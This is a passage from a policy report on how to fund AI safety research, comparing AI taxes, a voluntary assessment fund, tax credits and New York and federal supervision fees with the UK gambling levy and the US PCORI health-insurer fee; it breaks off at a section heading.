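Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, likewise warned that blocking data centres would send the business abroad. But Lincicome also wanted to abolish subsidies for data centres and predicted that companies would keep building without them because demand is so strong. If so, companies could probably bear a small tax as well. The prediction concerns American demand in 2026, though, and might not hold after a slump or in a smaller country.

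Some of the bills try to stop companies from escaping the tax. The Sanders bill would generally treat a foreign company that took over an American AI developer as American for tax purposes if the developer's old shareholders then owned more than half of the foreign company. It makes an exception if the combined group does substantial business in its new home country. The rule would deter companies from moving abroad only on paper, but it would not apply to developers that had never been American.

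How the tax affects foreign developers depends on whether it is based on where a company builds its models or where it sells them. A tax on all sales to American customers would treat American and Chinese developers alike in the United States, but it would keep them equal elsewhere only if it exempted exports. Models that anyone can download for free are harder to tax because there may be no sale. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), Casar's bill would charge the company that uses such a model, but only if it uses the model to cut workforce costs. A firm that used a free Chinese model for anything else would avoid the tax.

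Some supporters want the tax to slow AI companies down. Casar called in The American Prospect for an AI tax partly "to slow down job loss". Slower development might also help safety research catch up, but the tax could make the danger worse if it mainly shifts development to a country with weaker safety rules.

The objection is weaker against a tax just large enough to pay for safety research. Salinas expects the electricity tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. An eighth of that, $220 million, would be a little over 1% of what OpenAI alone spent on research and development in 2025. A charge of this size, shared among several companies, seems very unlikely to decide where any of them builds its next data centre.

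## The case for voluntary funds, tax credits and supervision fees

Some people who want more work on AI safety favor milder measures than a research levy. One proposal is for developers to agree to set up a common fund. Another is to cut taxes for developers that do more safety research themselves. New York has passed a compulsory charge, but only to cover the cost of its own oversight. Companies would probably resist these measures less than a levy, because the fund is voluntary, the tax cut benefits them and the charge is very small.

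### A fund that developers join by choice

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. More than twenty entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into TÜV, a system of independent inspection that now covers cars and medical devices. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie, writing in Tech Policy Press in July 2025, want AI companies to do something similar before a disaster.

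Koivula and Tlaie's AI Assessment Fund would collect money from frontier developers and pay outside experts to test AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would recruit the first members and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. Each company might then pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this spending at $19 billion to $100 billion for each of the top companies, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what a large American company pays its financial auditors. Five companies would give the fund $50 million to $250 million a year, and philanthropists could add to it.

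An independent non-profit organisation would run the fund, with advice from the industry and civil society. It would choose and pay the assessors, so no assessor would have to win a contract from the company it was testing. An assessor who worked with a single company would have to move on after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

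The proposal would not force developers to pay. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually offer cheaper cover to companies that accept independent assessment, and they want liability laws strong enough to make that cover worth having. Until then, the fund would depend on goodwill. It could expel a member that retaliated against an assessor but would have no power over companies that had never joined.

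Free-riding might not be a serious problem at this price. A company with $100 billion of capital spending would pay one dollar in every 2,000. There are so few frontier developers that everybody would notice which ones refused, and the bad publicity could easily hurt a company more than paying the fee. But a developer that expects an embarrassing assessment has a stronger reason to stay out than the fee. The fund might therefore have the most trouble testing the models that need testing most, especially before release, when testers need the developer's cooperation.

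The fund would also mainly pay for testing. Finding out whether a particular model can help build a weapon is useful, but it is different from inventing better tests or working out how to make models safe. Koivula and Tlaie expect the approved testing methods to improve as the technology advances, but they don't set aside money for developing them.

### Speed, antitrust and the freedom to leave

Companies can agree on voluntary measures much faster than legislatures pass laws. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development and promised outside evaluators access inside the company. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment. Before the end of the month, the leaders of six companies had signed a safety accord with President Trump, while Republican senators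 had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

The accord commits the companies to internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. It does not create a research fund, and Trump described it only as "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". A voluntary research fund could likewise lead to a law by giving legislators a working model to copy, but the companies could also use it as their best argument that no law is necessary.

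Agreements between competitors also carry antitrust risk. After the September pledges, four people who pay for AI chatbots filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. A fund that pays for testing is probably much safer than a joint slowdown because it doesn't restrict what anybody sells. Koivula and Tlaie still give the risk as one reason to have an independent organisation run the fund. A developer faces less of this risk when a statute requires it to pay.

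The bigger weakness of a voluntary fund is that companies can leave. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* cites OpenAI, which announced in 2023 that it would give 20% of its computing power to a new team working on severe risks from AI. Less than a year later, OpenAI had disbanded the team and both of its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A company might find it more embarrassing to leave a public agreement with its rivals than to disband an internal team, but the incentives that undid OpenAI's promise would remain.

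If one of five equal contributors left the Assessment Fund, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. Its managers would know this when they chose assessors and decided how hard to press an unhappy member. Letting the fund choose the assessors protects each assessor from any one company, but the fund still depends on every company's contributions. Members could sign binding ten-year contracts or pay ten years' contributions at the start. Either would make the research funding much more secure but would probably make companies slower to join.

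### A tax credit for research inside the companies

Haykel, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a tax credit to subsidise developers' safety research. Like supporters of a levy, Haykel starts from the free-riding problem, and adds that companies may fear safety research will delay their products. The credit would make this research cheaper for developers and would support it at the companies with the most expertise and the best access to frontier models.

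The credit would equal 25% of a developer's qualifying spending. To claim it, the developer would have to spend more on qualifying research than in the previous year and publish the findings, with redactions where security required them. It would also have to maintain a public plan for testing its models and responding to dangerous capabilities. The US Treasury and Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme.

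Haykel gives the example of an imaginary developer, Matrix, with $1 billion of income before tax and $40 million of qualifying research. The tax benefit is based on a quarter of the research spending, or $10 million, but its value is unclear because Haykel calls the $10 million both a tax credit and the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income. A true credit would take $10 million off the tax bill, so the government would pay for a quarter of the research. Exempting $10 million of income from the 21% federal corporate tax would cut the bill from $210 million to $207.9 million, so the government would pay for $2.1 million, or about a twentieth of the research.

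The example also omits what Matrix spent the year before. If the credit covers all qualifying spending whenever the total rises, a company can receive a large payment for a very small increase. Lawmakers could avoid this by giving the credit only on the increase. The table compares the two designs, assuming a true credit and spending of $40 million this year.

| Spending last year | New research this year | Credit on all spending | Credit on the increase only |
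|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $20 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| $39 million | $1 million | $10 million | $250,000 |
| $40 million | None | None | None |

In the second row, the broader credit costs taxpayers $10 million for $1 million of extra research. Even the narrower credit would often reward increases that would have happened without it, since a fast-growing developer is likely to expand its safety team along with the rest of the company.

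A 25% credit is also too small to overcome much free-riding. In the earlier example of five firms, each $1 million of research was worth $400,000 to the firm that paid for it. The credit would reduce the firm's cost to $750,000, so the firm would still lose money, and only a credit above 60% would make the research profitable. A 25% credit can tip the decision on projects that already almost pay for themselves. It would not persuade a company to fund a study whose results would hurt its sales by more than the credit is worth.

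An ordinary tax credit has no immediate value to a company that owes no tax, and according to Ramzanali, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI owed none. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, so that the government would pay the company its value, or letting the company sell it to a firm that does owe tax. With a refundable credit, taxpayers would in effect be giving research grants to some of the best-funded companies in the world.

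The developer would choose the research, and the government would only define what qualifies. Haykel's eight categories are broad. They include alignment (getting AI systems to follow human values) and protection against attacks, but also data privacy, fairness and research on how people work with AI. Work that improves a developer's own product could qualify under several of these. The publication rule would let rivals and academics use the results, but it wouldn't address research that a company decides not to start.

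For these reasons, the tax credit is a reasonable way to get somewhat more of the research developers already like. It would be easy to combine with a fund for the research they avoid, but it isn't much of a substitute for one.

### New York's charge for oversight

Like a levy, a supervision fee is compulsory, so companies cannot free-ride or withdraw. It also lets legislators apply the polluter-pays principle without deciding how much research is enough or who should do it.

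Section 1428 of the amended RAISE Act sets out New York's charge. It applies to large frontier developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in the state. The New York State Senate text exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI. Each developer that pays the charge must also file a statement of its ownership and contacts and renew it at least every two years.

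The state's Department of Financial Services will divide its costs among the developers in "pro rata shares". This normally means in proportion to some measure, but the act doesn't specify which. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and three developers have revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion. They would pay $3.6 million, $1.8 million and $600,000 if the department divided the cost in proportion to revenue, or $2 million each if it divided the cost equally. The act lets the office settle such questions through regulations.

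The money may cover the operating expenses of administering the act, including "all direct and indirect costs". The office has to review incident reports, receive summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that developers use internally, and publish a list of registered developers. The act doesn't authorise research grants. The office could probably commission a small study for its yearly report, which may include anything it considers relevant to model safety, and treat the cost as an administrative expense. It would be much harder to justify a university programme on controlling advanced AI that way, and a developer could reasonably object to paying for it.

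Outside researchers won't get much data from the oversight either. The act exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from the state's public records law, and the yearly report can describe incidents only in anonymous, combined form.

No developer has paid the charge yet, because the act that imposes it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office may fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its statement or to correct false information in it, and may recover an amount equal to any unpaid assessment. These sums are trivial for companies of this size, so the ban on operating without payment is a much stronger reason to comply.

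### Fees in the federal FRONTIER Act

The federal bill closest to New York's law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would raise even less. It would charge fees to large frontier developers, which it defines by their revenue and AI spending over three years. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

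The fees would cover only the cost of registration, under which developers file a yearly statement and the Commerce Department publishes a list of developers. A developer that paid late would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. Congress would have to use the general budget to fund the department's work licensing outside verifiers, reviewing incident reports and issuing emergency orders to suspend dangerous models. The bill also contains no money for research.

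Congress has not passed the bill. On 16 September, Trahan, Obernolte and eight other members urged House leaders to act on AI legislation immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). By the next day, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In early November, the FRONTIER Act was still a proposal (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). By then Anthropic had circulated a rival draft, which some safety advocates criticised as weaker.

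The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found it unclear what form AI legislation would take.

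### Who pays the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to pay the people who check them. Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to see whether it was following its own safety plan. The biggest developers, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their plans and other precautions were good enough.

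The bill lets a developer pay its auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The section on verification organisations has no such payment rule. It requires the developer to "retain" the verifier, which presumably means paying it, and leaves the Commerce Department to write rules on conflicts of interest. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would also have to disclose its funding and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress a bad one.

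These safeguards still leave the developer free to choose its verifier. A verifier with a fixed fee still wants the contract renewed, and a developer that disliked a report could hire a more lenient verifier next time. The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict, since the department could revoke the licence of one that missed serious weaknesses in a developer's precautions. But it would also protect them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless somebody could prove wilful misconduct.

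*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a later blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the tax credit, proposes stricter arrangements. Government examiners would do all the checking at first, because the group thinks there is no healthy market of private verifiers yet. If one emerged, developers' fees would go through a fund run by the regulator. The regulator would cap the share of a verifier's revenue from any one developer, and verifiers would have to rotate. The group also opposes legal immunity for verifiers once the government relies mainly on their work.

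Sending the fees through a fund would help less if the developer still picked the verifier. The blueprint's final phase would partly address this by having the government assign a second verifier for each type of risk, alongside the one the developer chooses. The AI Assessment Fund would choose all the assessors, but developers would not have to join it. A law could combine New York's compulsory payment with the Assessment Fund's independent selection. It would then have most of what a research levy needs, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the fund could pay for research as well as inspections.

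## Whether compulsory payment makes research independent: the UK gambling levy

British gambling companies paid for research on gambling harm voluntarily until April 2025, when a compulsory levy replaced their donations. The change is a good test of whether compulsory payment makes research independent of the companies that fund it.

Under the old system, operators had to give something but chose how much. In 2022–23 they gave about £53 million. More than £46 million of this went to GambleAware, a charity that funded treatment, publicity and research, according to the government's 2023 *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy*. Critics objected that the donors could choose which charity to fund and then change their minds. In 2019 the largest operators promised a big increase, intended for a new charity, Action Against Gambling Harms. In June 2020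 they announced that the money, £100 million, would go to GambleAware instead, as Wise (2020) reported in *Gambling*. Wardle, Banks and colleagues (2020) argued in *Open letter from UK based academic scientists to the secretaries of state* that companies could influence research simply by deciding whom to fund, and asked for a statutory levy.

It is harder to show that the companies controlled GambleAware's research. Baroness Armstrong, a former trustee of the charity, told the House of Lords that she did not think she had met anybody from the industry since 2005 (Hansard, 2025). She also said that research GambleAware had commissioned from Bristol University found that gambling advertising mostly affects people who are already close to harm. Bookmakers would not have wanted to pay for that finding.

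But distrust of the money did harm whether or not the money biased anyone. In April 2022 NHS England stopped accepting the £1.2 million a year that GambleAware had been giving its specialist clinics, because the funding was voluntary and came from the industry. Experts quoted by Medical Xpress (2022) said many universities' own rules barred them from taking such money, even through a third party. Some capable researchers therefore stayed out of the field.

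### A power that nobody used for twenty years

Section 123 of the *Gambling Act 2005* allows ministers to make operators pay a levy and to set the amount. No government used this power until ministers made the levy regulations on 25 February 2025.

By then, the case for a levy depended less on the amount of money than it once had. Voluntary contributions had risen from around £10 million in 2019 to around £50 million in 2023. The Betting and Gaming Council, a trade body whose members make up about 90% of the industry, had also offered to go further, with its online members paying 1% of their yield and its casinos with physical premises paying 0.4%, the same rates the government then proposed for the levy.

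The government could probably have raised a similar sum by accepting the operators' offer of voluntary payments. It chose a levy because it wanted long-term funding, equal treatment of operators and independence "beyond absolute doubt". AI developers might well make a similar offer if a legislature threatened them with a levy. The British government objected that companies could still move or withdraw voluntary payments, even if the amount was right.

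### From an operator's bill to a research grant

The levy is charged on gross gambling yield, which is stakes minus winnings. This is much larger than profit, because the operator pays for staff, advertising and taxes out of it. The table gives the main rates and the amount that reaches research from each £1 million of yield.

| Type of operator | Rate | Levy on £1 million | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
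| Online casinos, betting and bingo; gambling software | 1.1% | £11,000 | £2,200 |
| Casinos and betting shops with physical premises | 0.5% | £5,000 | £1,000 |
| Bookmakers at racecourses and dog tracks; bingo halls; adult arcades | 0.2% | £2,000 | £400 |
| Family arcades; pool betting; gaming-machine suppliers | 0.1% | £1,000 | £200 |

Charity lotteries also pay 0.1%, but only on what remains after they pay out prizes and fund good causes. The National Lottery is exempt because it operates under a separate law and already contributes to good causes.

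A company pays separately for each kind of licence it holds. Suppose a bookmaker has £200 million of yield from its online casino and £50 million from its betting shops. It owes £2.2 million for the casino and £250,000 for the shops, or £2.45 million in total. Half of that (£1.225 million) goes to treatment, £735,000 to prevention and £490,000 to research.

These sums are small compared with gambling taxes. The duty on online gaming rose to 40% in April 2026, according to *UK Remote Gaming Duty Now Half Of All Gambling Tax Receipts* (2026). On roughly the same base, the bookmaker would owe about £80 million in duty for its online casino alone.

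The Commission calculates each bill from figures that operators already report to it and sends the invoices on 1 September. According to the UK Government's guidance for operators, gifts to charities do not reduce the bill, so a company cannot meet its obligation by funding a researcher it likes.

Ministers decide how to split the levy, and the Gambling Commission needs the consent of the Treasury and the culture secretary to spend the money. NHS England leads on treatment in England, and the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of the health department, leads on prevention. The Scottish and Welsh governments share in both. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) runs the research programme, but a small part of the research money goes to the Commission for studies that inform regulation.

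The Gambling Levy Programme Board monitors the spending and the results but leaves decisions on individual grants to UKRI and the other public bodies. Each body also writes its own policy on conflicts of interest, according to an answer from the gambling minister, Baroness Twycross, published in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2026). The government had also planned an advisory group of outside experts. By December 2025 it had renamed the group the Delivery Group and made it a forum for officials and the bodies that spend the money, according to Hansard.

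### The first grants

The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, subject to final checks, which was more than twice what operators had given in 2022–23. A fifth of that would be about £24 million, but the research budget for 2025–26 was £22.1 million, according to the University of Glasgow's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* (2026). If that budget was a fifth of the total, receipts would be about £110 million.

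Refunds may explain the difference. The Commission at first billed operators for some gambling by customers outside Great Britain. It later decided that the regulations covered only customers in Great Britain, cancelled those bills and promised to repay the money by the end of February 2026.

By May 2026 the research money had paid for 32 rapid evidence reviews, 19 partnerships, four fellowships for researchers working with government bodies, and a national centre called Gambling Harms Research UK. The reviews summarise existing studies and cost up to £50,000 each. King's College London and the universities of Glasgow, Sheffield and Swansea run the centre together. It coordinates the partnerships and must pass on at least a fifth of its funds to other projects. Its director is Heather Wardle, the first signatory of the 2020 letter calling for a levy.

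The partnerships have mostly been preparing for research. One at Sheffield is a twelve-month project to choose priorities and write a proposal for a four-year programme on treatment and recovery (Sheffield Addictions Research Group, *A Co-produced Research Partnership to Transform the UK Gambling Harm Support*, 2026). UKRI plans to give successful partnerships up to £5 million each in a second phase. Nineteen awards of that size would cost £95 million, about four years of the entire research budget, so UKRI will presumably turn many partnerships down.

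In September 2026 UKRI also offered £18 million for ordinary research projects costing up to £2 million each. Researchers have until 8 December to apply, according to UKRI's *Gambling harms research grants*.

### The dispute over industry partners

UKRI invited bids for the centre in June 2025. The original notice called partnerships with charities, public bodies and industry "essential". Focus Gaming News' *Researchers claim studies funded by new UK gambling levy could have conflict* reported that the notice also encouraged companies to help lead the work. A group of public health researchers warned that UKRI's rules would not protect the research from the industry.

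The critics also worried about the choice of topics. Will Prochaska, director of the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, told Times Higher Education (*Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy*, 2025) that companies had always been comfortable with studies of what makes individual gamblers vulnerable, but less keen on studies of addictive products and advertising. If he is right, the industry could benefit from a research programme even if every study in it was honest, as long as the studies focused on gamblers and not on companies.

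UKRI replied that it did not require researchers to work with gambling companies. It would allow contact only when good research required it, and then only for a limited time and a specific purpose. The programme would study both individual and structural causes of harm.

UKRI also revised the notice repeatedly. Under the later version, companies that pay the levy may not lead a project or receive any of the research money, and researchers should not hold grants from those companies at the same time. A company may supply data if UKRI approves in advance, but it may not fund the study directly or co-author it. In September 2025 UKRI added a research theme on operators' practices, including product design.

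The critics therefore got much of what they had asked for. But the final notice was still confusing, because it continued to call partnerships with industry essential while banning most contact with industries that harm public health.

Others thought UKRI had given in to the wrong side. Velvet Glove, Iron Fist's *The battle for the gambling levy millions* (2025), a blog post hostile to the campaigners, describes letters to the government from academics, parliamentarians and the charity Gambling with Lives. It argues that the letter writers wanted to exclude researchers who see problem gambling as a psychological disorder, and to fund studies that would support restrictions already decided on.

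That is a reasonable worry about any public research fund, since organised campaigners can pressure officials just as companies can. Here the pressure seems to have widened the programme, because mental health, individual risk factors and treatment remained on UKRI's list of themes alongside advertising and operators' practices.

### Researchers who took the old money

Some academics wanted UKRI to exclude anyone who had recently received money from GambleAware or similar bodies. The proposed bans ran for at least three years, and Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, said five years was good practice in such fields. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, answered that this would shut out nearly every established gambling researcher in Britain.

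The 2020 letter supports McAlaney's description of the field. Of its 48 signatories, 17, including Wardle, declared past or current funding from GambleAware, yet they asked the government to replace the system that supplied the charity's money. Past funding therefore does not reliably predict whether a researcher will defend the industry, although it may have affected which questions people studied.

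UKRI decided against a general ban and relies on peer review and declarations of interest. In July, UKRI (2026) issued a form for people taking part in the programme to declare shares and other financial interests, personal connections, and membership of organisations, including charities. The declarations can therefore reveal ties to campaign groups as well as companies.

A new fund for AI safety would probably face the same problem. Many of the people best qualified to do the research will have worked for an AI developer or taken grants from one, and a strict ban on people with such ties would leave the fund with fewer experts.

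### What the levy leaves in other hands

Operators still control much of the data, including detailed records of how their customers bet. Lord Watts told the House of Lords that poor access to data had held back academic studies. The levy regulations require companies to pay, but not to share data. For the centre, UKRI asked applicants who had already arranged access to data to include a letter of support from whoever controlled it. A company could still favour researchers it trusted by giving data only to them.

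Ministers have gained influence too. The culture department helped assess the bids for the centre, although UKRI made the final decision. UKRI also told applicants to leave room for government priorities as they developed. This influence could make the research more useful, because studies that answer a minister's question are more likely to affect policy. It could also steer researchers away from questions ministers would rather avoid.

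The Treasury has a direct interest in the results. The duty on online gaming made up half of all gambling tax receipts between April and July 2026, so research that led to much tighter limits on online casinos would reduce government revenue as well as the companies' income. Ministers have accepted some of that loss. Alongside the levy, they introduced maximum stakes on online slot games of £5 for most adults and £2 for people aged 18 to 24.

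### Operators' objections and the changeover

The industry's main alternative to the levy was its trade body's offer to pay more voluntarily. Some operators were also under financial pressure. Between its 2023 proposal and the final regulations, the government cut the rate for pool betting from 1% online and 0.4% elsewhere to 0.1%, and raised the main online rate from 1% to 1.1%. It also dropped a plan to exempt operators with yields below £500,000, which means many small firms now pay something.

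Companies also worry about competition from unlicensed gambling websites abroad, which pay no levy. Lord Watts said that this market was growing very fast. But the levy is 1.1% of yield and the duty on online gaming is much higher, so the levy is unlikely to be the main reason a customer leaves a licensed website.

The changeover was harder for the charities and researchers who depended on voluntary contributions. The requirement for operators to make these contributions ended on 31 March 2025, but the first levy payments were not due until the end of September. In February 2025 Armstrong warned that OHID had only three staff and was not ready to start commissioning prevention work. Charities in England could not expect prevention grants from the levy until April 2026, when GambleAware's commissioning was due to end.

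Other money helped to fill the gap. The Gambling Commission had directed some payments from companies that broke its rules to a fund for organisations facing disruption. The reserves of GamCare, the charity that runs the national gambling helpline, rose to £16 million in 2025–26, according to *GamCare Reserves Hit £16m Ahead Of Levy Shift* (2026). By November 2026 the prevention fund for England listed 40 charities and other groups, according to Tupikova's *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (2026). The seven latest additions included Gambling with Lives, which had lobbied over the research programme.

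Research was also slow to start. UKRI extended the bidding deadline for the centre to November 2025, and the centre opened in May 2026, more than a year after the levy began. UKRI also postponed the start of the larger partnership projects from October 2026 to September 2027. Public arguments about conflicts of interest caused some of this delay, but any new programme would have needed time to set rules, judge bids and hire researchers.

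### New Zealand's levy

New Zealand included a problem gambling levy in its Gambling Act of 2003. The Ministry of Health pays for research, prevention and treatment from general taxation, and the Treasury then recovers the cost from gambling companies. A formula sets each sector's share based on how much players lose in that sector and how many people seek treatment because of it. In 2023 the rate was 0.56% for casinos and 0.78% for gaming machines elsewhere.

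Suppose the ministry needs NZ$20 million, and casinos account for 30% of players' losses but only 10% of the people seeking treatment. If the formula gave the two measures equal weight, casinos would pay 20% of the bill, or NZ$4 million. Operators whose customers suffer more harm would pay more for each dollar they earned. The British rates also reflect differences in harm and costs between types of gambling, but ministers set them directly.

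The New Zealand system also avoids tying research spending to revenue, which is an objection to earmarked levies. The government there decides how much to spend and then sets the levy to match, whereas Britain's research budget rises and falls with the industry. The yield of Britain's whole gambling market grew by 4.4% to £17.46 billion in the year to March 2026 (Dawson, 2026, *Britain's gambling market grows to £17.46 billion in FY2026*), so the levy's income will probably grow a little too.

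But New Zealand's method gives companies a reason to lobby against research spending, because every extra dollar in the ministry's budget adds to their bills. A British operator owes the same amount this year whether UKRI spends the money on one study or fifty, and can reduce its future bills only by persuading ministers to change the rates.

In 2017–18, when Britain still relied on donations, it spent less than £1.5 million on preventing gambling harm, while New Zealand spent over £9 million, according to Drink and Drugs News' *Time for a compulsory tax on the gambling industry, say academics*. That was about 2p per person in Britain and £1.90 in New Zealand. New Zealand's compulsory levy probably explains part of this difference, but its government may also have already cared more about the problem.

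### Independence after twenty months

The levy has ended the kind of influence that operators used in 2020, because they can no longer move £100 million from one charity to another or withdraw it. Public bodies also trust the new money more. NHS England, which refused the industry's donations in 2022, now commissions treatment with money from the same companies.

UKRI has funded research that operators might prefer to avoid, including reviews of restrictions on gambling marketing, sponsorship in sport, and how commercial practices contribute to harm. It has also funded work on sleep, debt, crime and relapse, so the programme has not focused only on blaming the companies.

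It is too early to tell whether the findings will differ. GambleAware paid for the Bristol research on advertising under the old system, so one unwelcome study from the new programme would not prove that the levy had made researchers freer. Comparing all the projects funded under each system would give better evidence, including how many examined companies' products and marketing, and how many unwelcome results the researchers published. The largest levy-funded projects can run for four years from September 2027, so some of their results may not appear until after 2030, when the research programme's current term ends.

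## Who decides what is studied: PCORI and the US health insurer fee

The US fee on health insurance has paid for studies for more than a decade, so it has produced far more research to examine than Britain's gambling levy. Most of the money goes to the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which compares treatments that doctors already use.

One PCORI trial compared aspirin with heparin, an injected blood thinner, for preventing clots after a fracture. Patients did about equally well on both, and those given aspirin were more likely to keep taking it, according to *Comparative Effectiveness Research* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The trial cost $11.2 million. Companies that sell heparin had little reason to pay for it, and aspirin is too cheap for anyone else to make much money from the answer.

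Congress authorised PCORI in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. It is a private non-profit corporation funded with public money. GAO's *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute* (2026) describes it as neither an agency nor an establishment of the US government.

### A fee for every insured person

Insurance companies pay the fee on the policies they sell, and employers that cover their workers' medical bills themselves pay it on their own plans. The fee is based on the average number of people covered during the year. The IRS guidance page *10-Year extension of Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund fee* lists several ways to count them, such as an actual count or a snapshot.

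The fee started at $1 a person and rose to $2 a year later. Since October 2014, the Treasury has increased it each year by the projected percentage growth in national health spending per person. The IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025) sets it at $3.84 for plan years ending between October 2025 and September 2026, up from $3.47. If the next projected increase were 5%, the fee would rise to about $4.03.

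A plan covering 10,000 people therefore owes $38,400. An employer whose plan year was the calendar year 2025 had to pay by 31 July 2026. The fee for a family of four is about $15 a year, while a family plan from an American employer usually costs more than $20,000.

The fee goes into a trust fund along with money from the Treasury. At first, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, also contributed. The Congressional Research Service put the fund's total for 2018 at $615 million. Of this, $150 million was appropriated from the Treasury, which leaves $465 million from the fee and Medicare. Medicare paid a little over $2 for each of the roughly 60 million people it covered, so the fee probably raised about $330 million, or a little over half of the total.

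When Congress renewed the fund in December 2019, it dropped the Medicare transfer and raised the appropriation to $275.5 million for 2020, with increases each year to $399 million in 2029. The new appropriation was about as large as the old one and the Medicare transfer combined. Since then the fee per person has grown faster than the appropriation, and the fee now probably supplies about three-fifths of the fund. The appropriation follows a fixed schedule and doesn't match fee revenue, so taxpayers would owe the same amount even if the fee raised nothing.

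PCORI gets 80% of the fund and the Department of Health and Human Services gets 20%. Four-fifths of the department's share has gone to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), whose job is to tell doctors and patients about the findings. The rest pays for better health data. Of the $38,400 bill, PCORI would receive $30,720, AHRQ $6,144 and the data work $1,536.

PCORI can spend its share until 2029 without asking Congress for a new appropriation each year, though a later Congress could still pass a law cancelling the money.

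### Who sits on the board

The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, appoints nearly all of PCORI's board. This keeps the choice away from the president and the health secretary, but it also means that GAO reviews the work of a board its own head selected. The Affordable Care Act divided the seats by interest group.

| Group | Seats under the 2010 law |
|---|---|
| Doctors, nurses, hospitals and other providers | 7 |
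| Patients and consumers | 3 |
| Insurers and employers that pay for care | 3 |
| Makers of drugs, devices and diagnostic tests | 3 |
| Federal and state health programmes | 2 |
| Heads of AHRQ and the National Institutes of Health | 2 |
| Independent health researchers | 1 |

The groups that owe the fee originally had three of the 21 seats. The 2019 renewal allowed them up to two more, which still leaves them far from a majority. Drug and device makers also have three seats, although they don't pay the fee as manufacturers.

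The arrangement isn't fully at arm's length, because payers help to set the research priorities. Providers, payers and manufacturers together had 13 of the original 21 seats, so people with money at stake in the findings could outvote everybody else. But they would seldom want to vote together, because their interests differ. Insurers would welcome evidence in favour of a cheap drug, while the maker of its expensive rival would not. A surgeon and a drug maker may disagree about whether to operate. The board relies on these opposing interests as much as on keeping out people with a stake in the findings.

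An AI safety board would be harder to balance this way. Developers compete, but they might all prefer to avoid a study that could lead to stricter rules for the industry. The board would need members who gain from findings that developers don't want, which might include insurers that cover AI accidents or companies that would be liable for harm done by models they had bought.

Health insurers pay for research that mostly tests other companies' products, whereas an AI developer would pay for research on its own products.

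### Disclosure, peer review and publication

Board members must disclose financial and personal ties that could bias them, and withdraw from decisions that those ties affect. PCORI must publish the disclosures. It may not accept gifts, so a drug company cannot add to the budget for a topic it likes.

Every original study must go through PCORI's own peer review, in addition to any review by a journal. Specialists in research methods, experts on the disease, and patients or carers read the draft report, and the researchers revise it. PCORI must then post a summary within 90 days. GAO found that PCORI met this deadline for every study from 2020 to 2024. Full reports took a median of about a year, slightly longer than PCORI's target in most years.

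Researchers must also make their journal articles free to read, which makes it hard for insurers, board members or the researchers themselves to hide a result. Without such a duty, a developer-funded AI study could stay hidden even if the developer had no say in how the researchers conducted it.

One of the publication rules could weaken researchers' independence. The Affordable Care Act requires articles to be "entirely consistent with the evidence" from the study. If PCORI decides that an article breaks this rule, it must refuse the responsible institution new contracts for at least five years. The rule discourages exaggeration. But honest researchers often disagree about what their data show, and a university that depends on PCORI would have a strong reason to choose the more cautious reading.

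### The limits on studying cost

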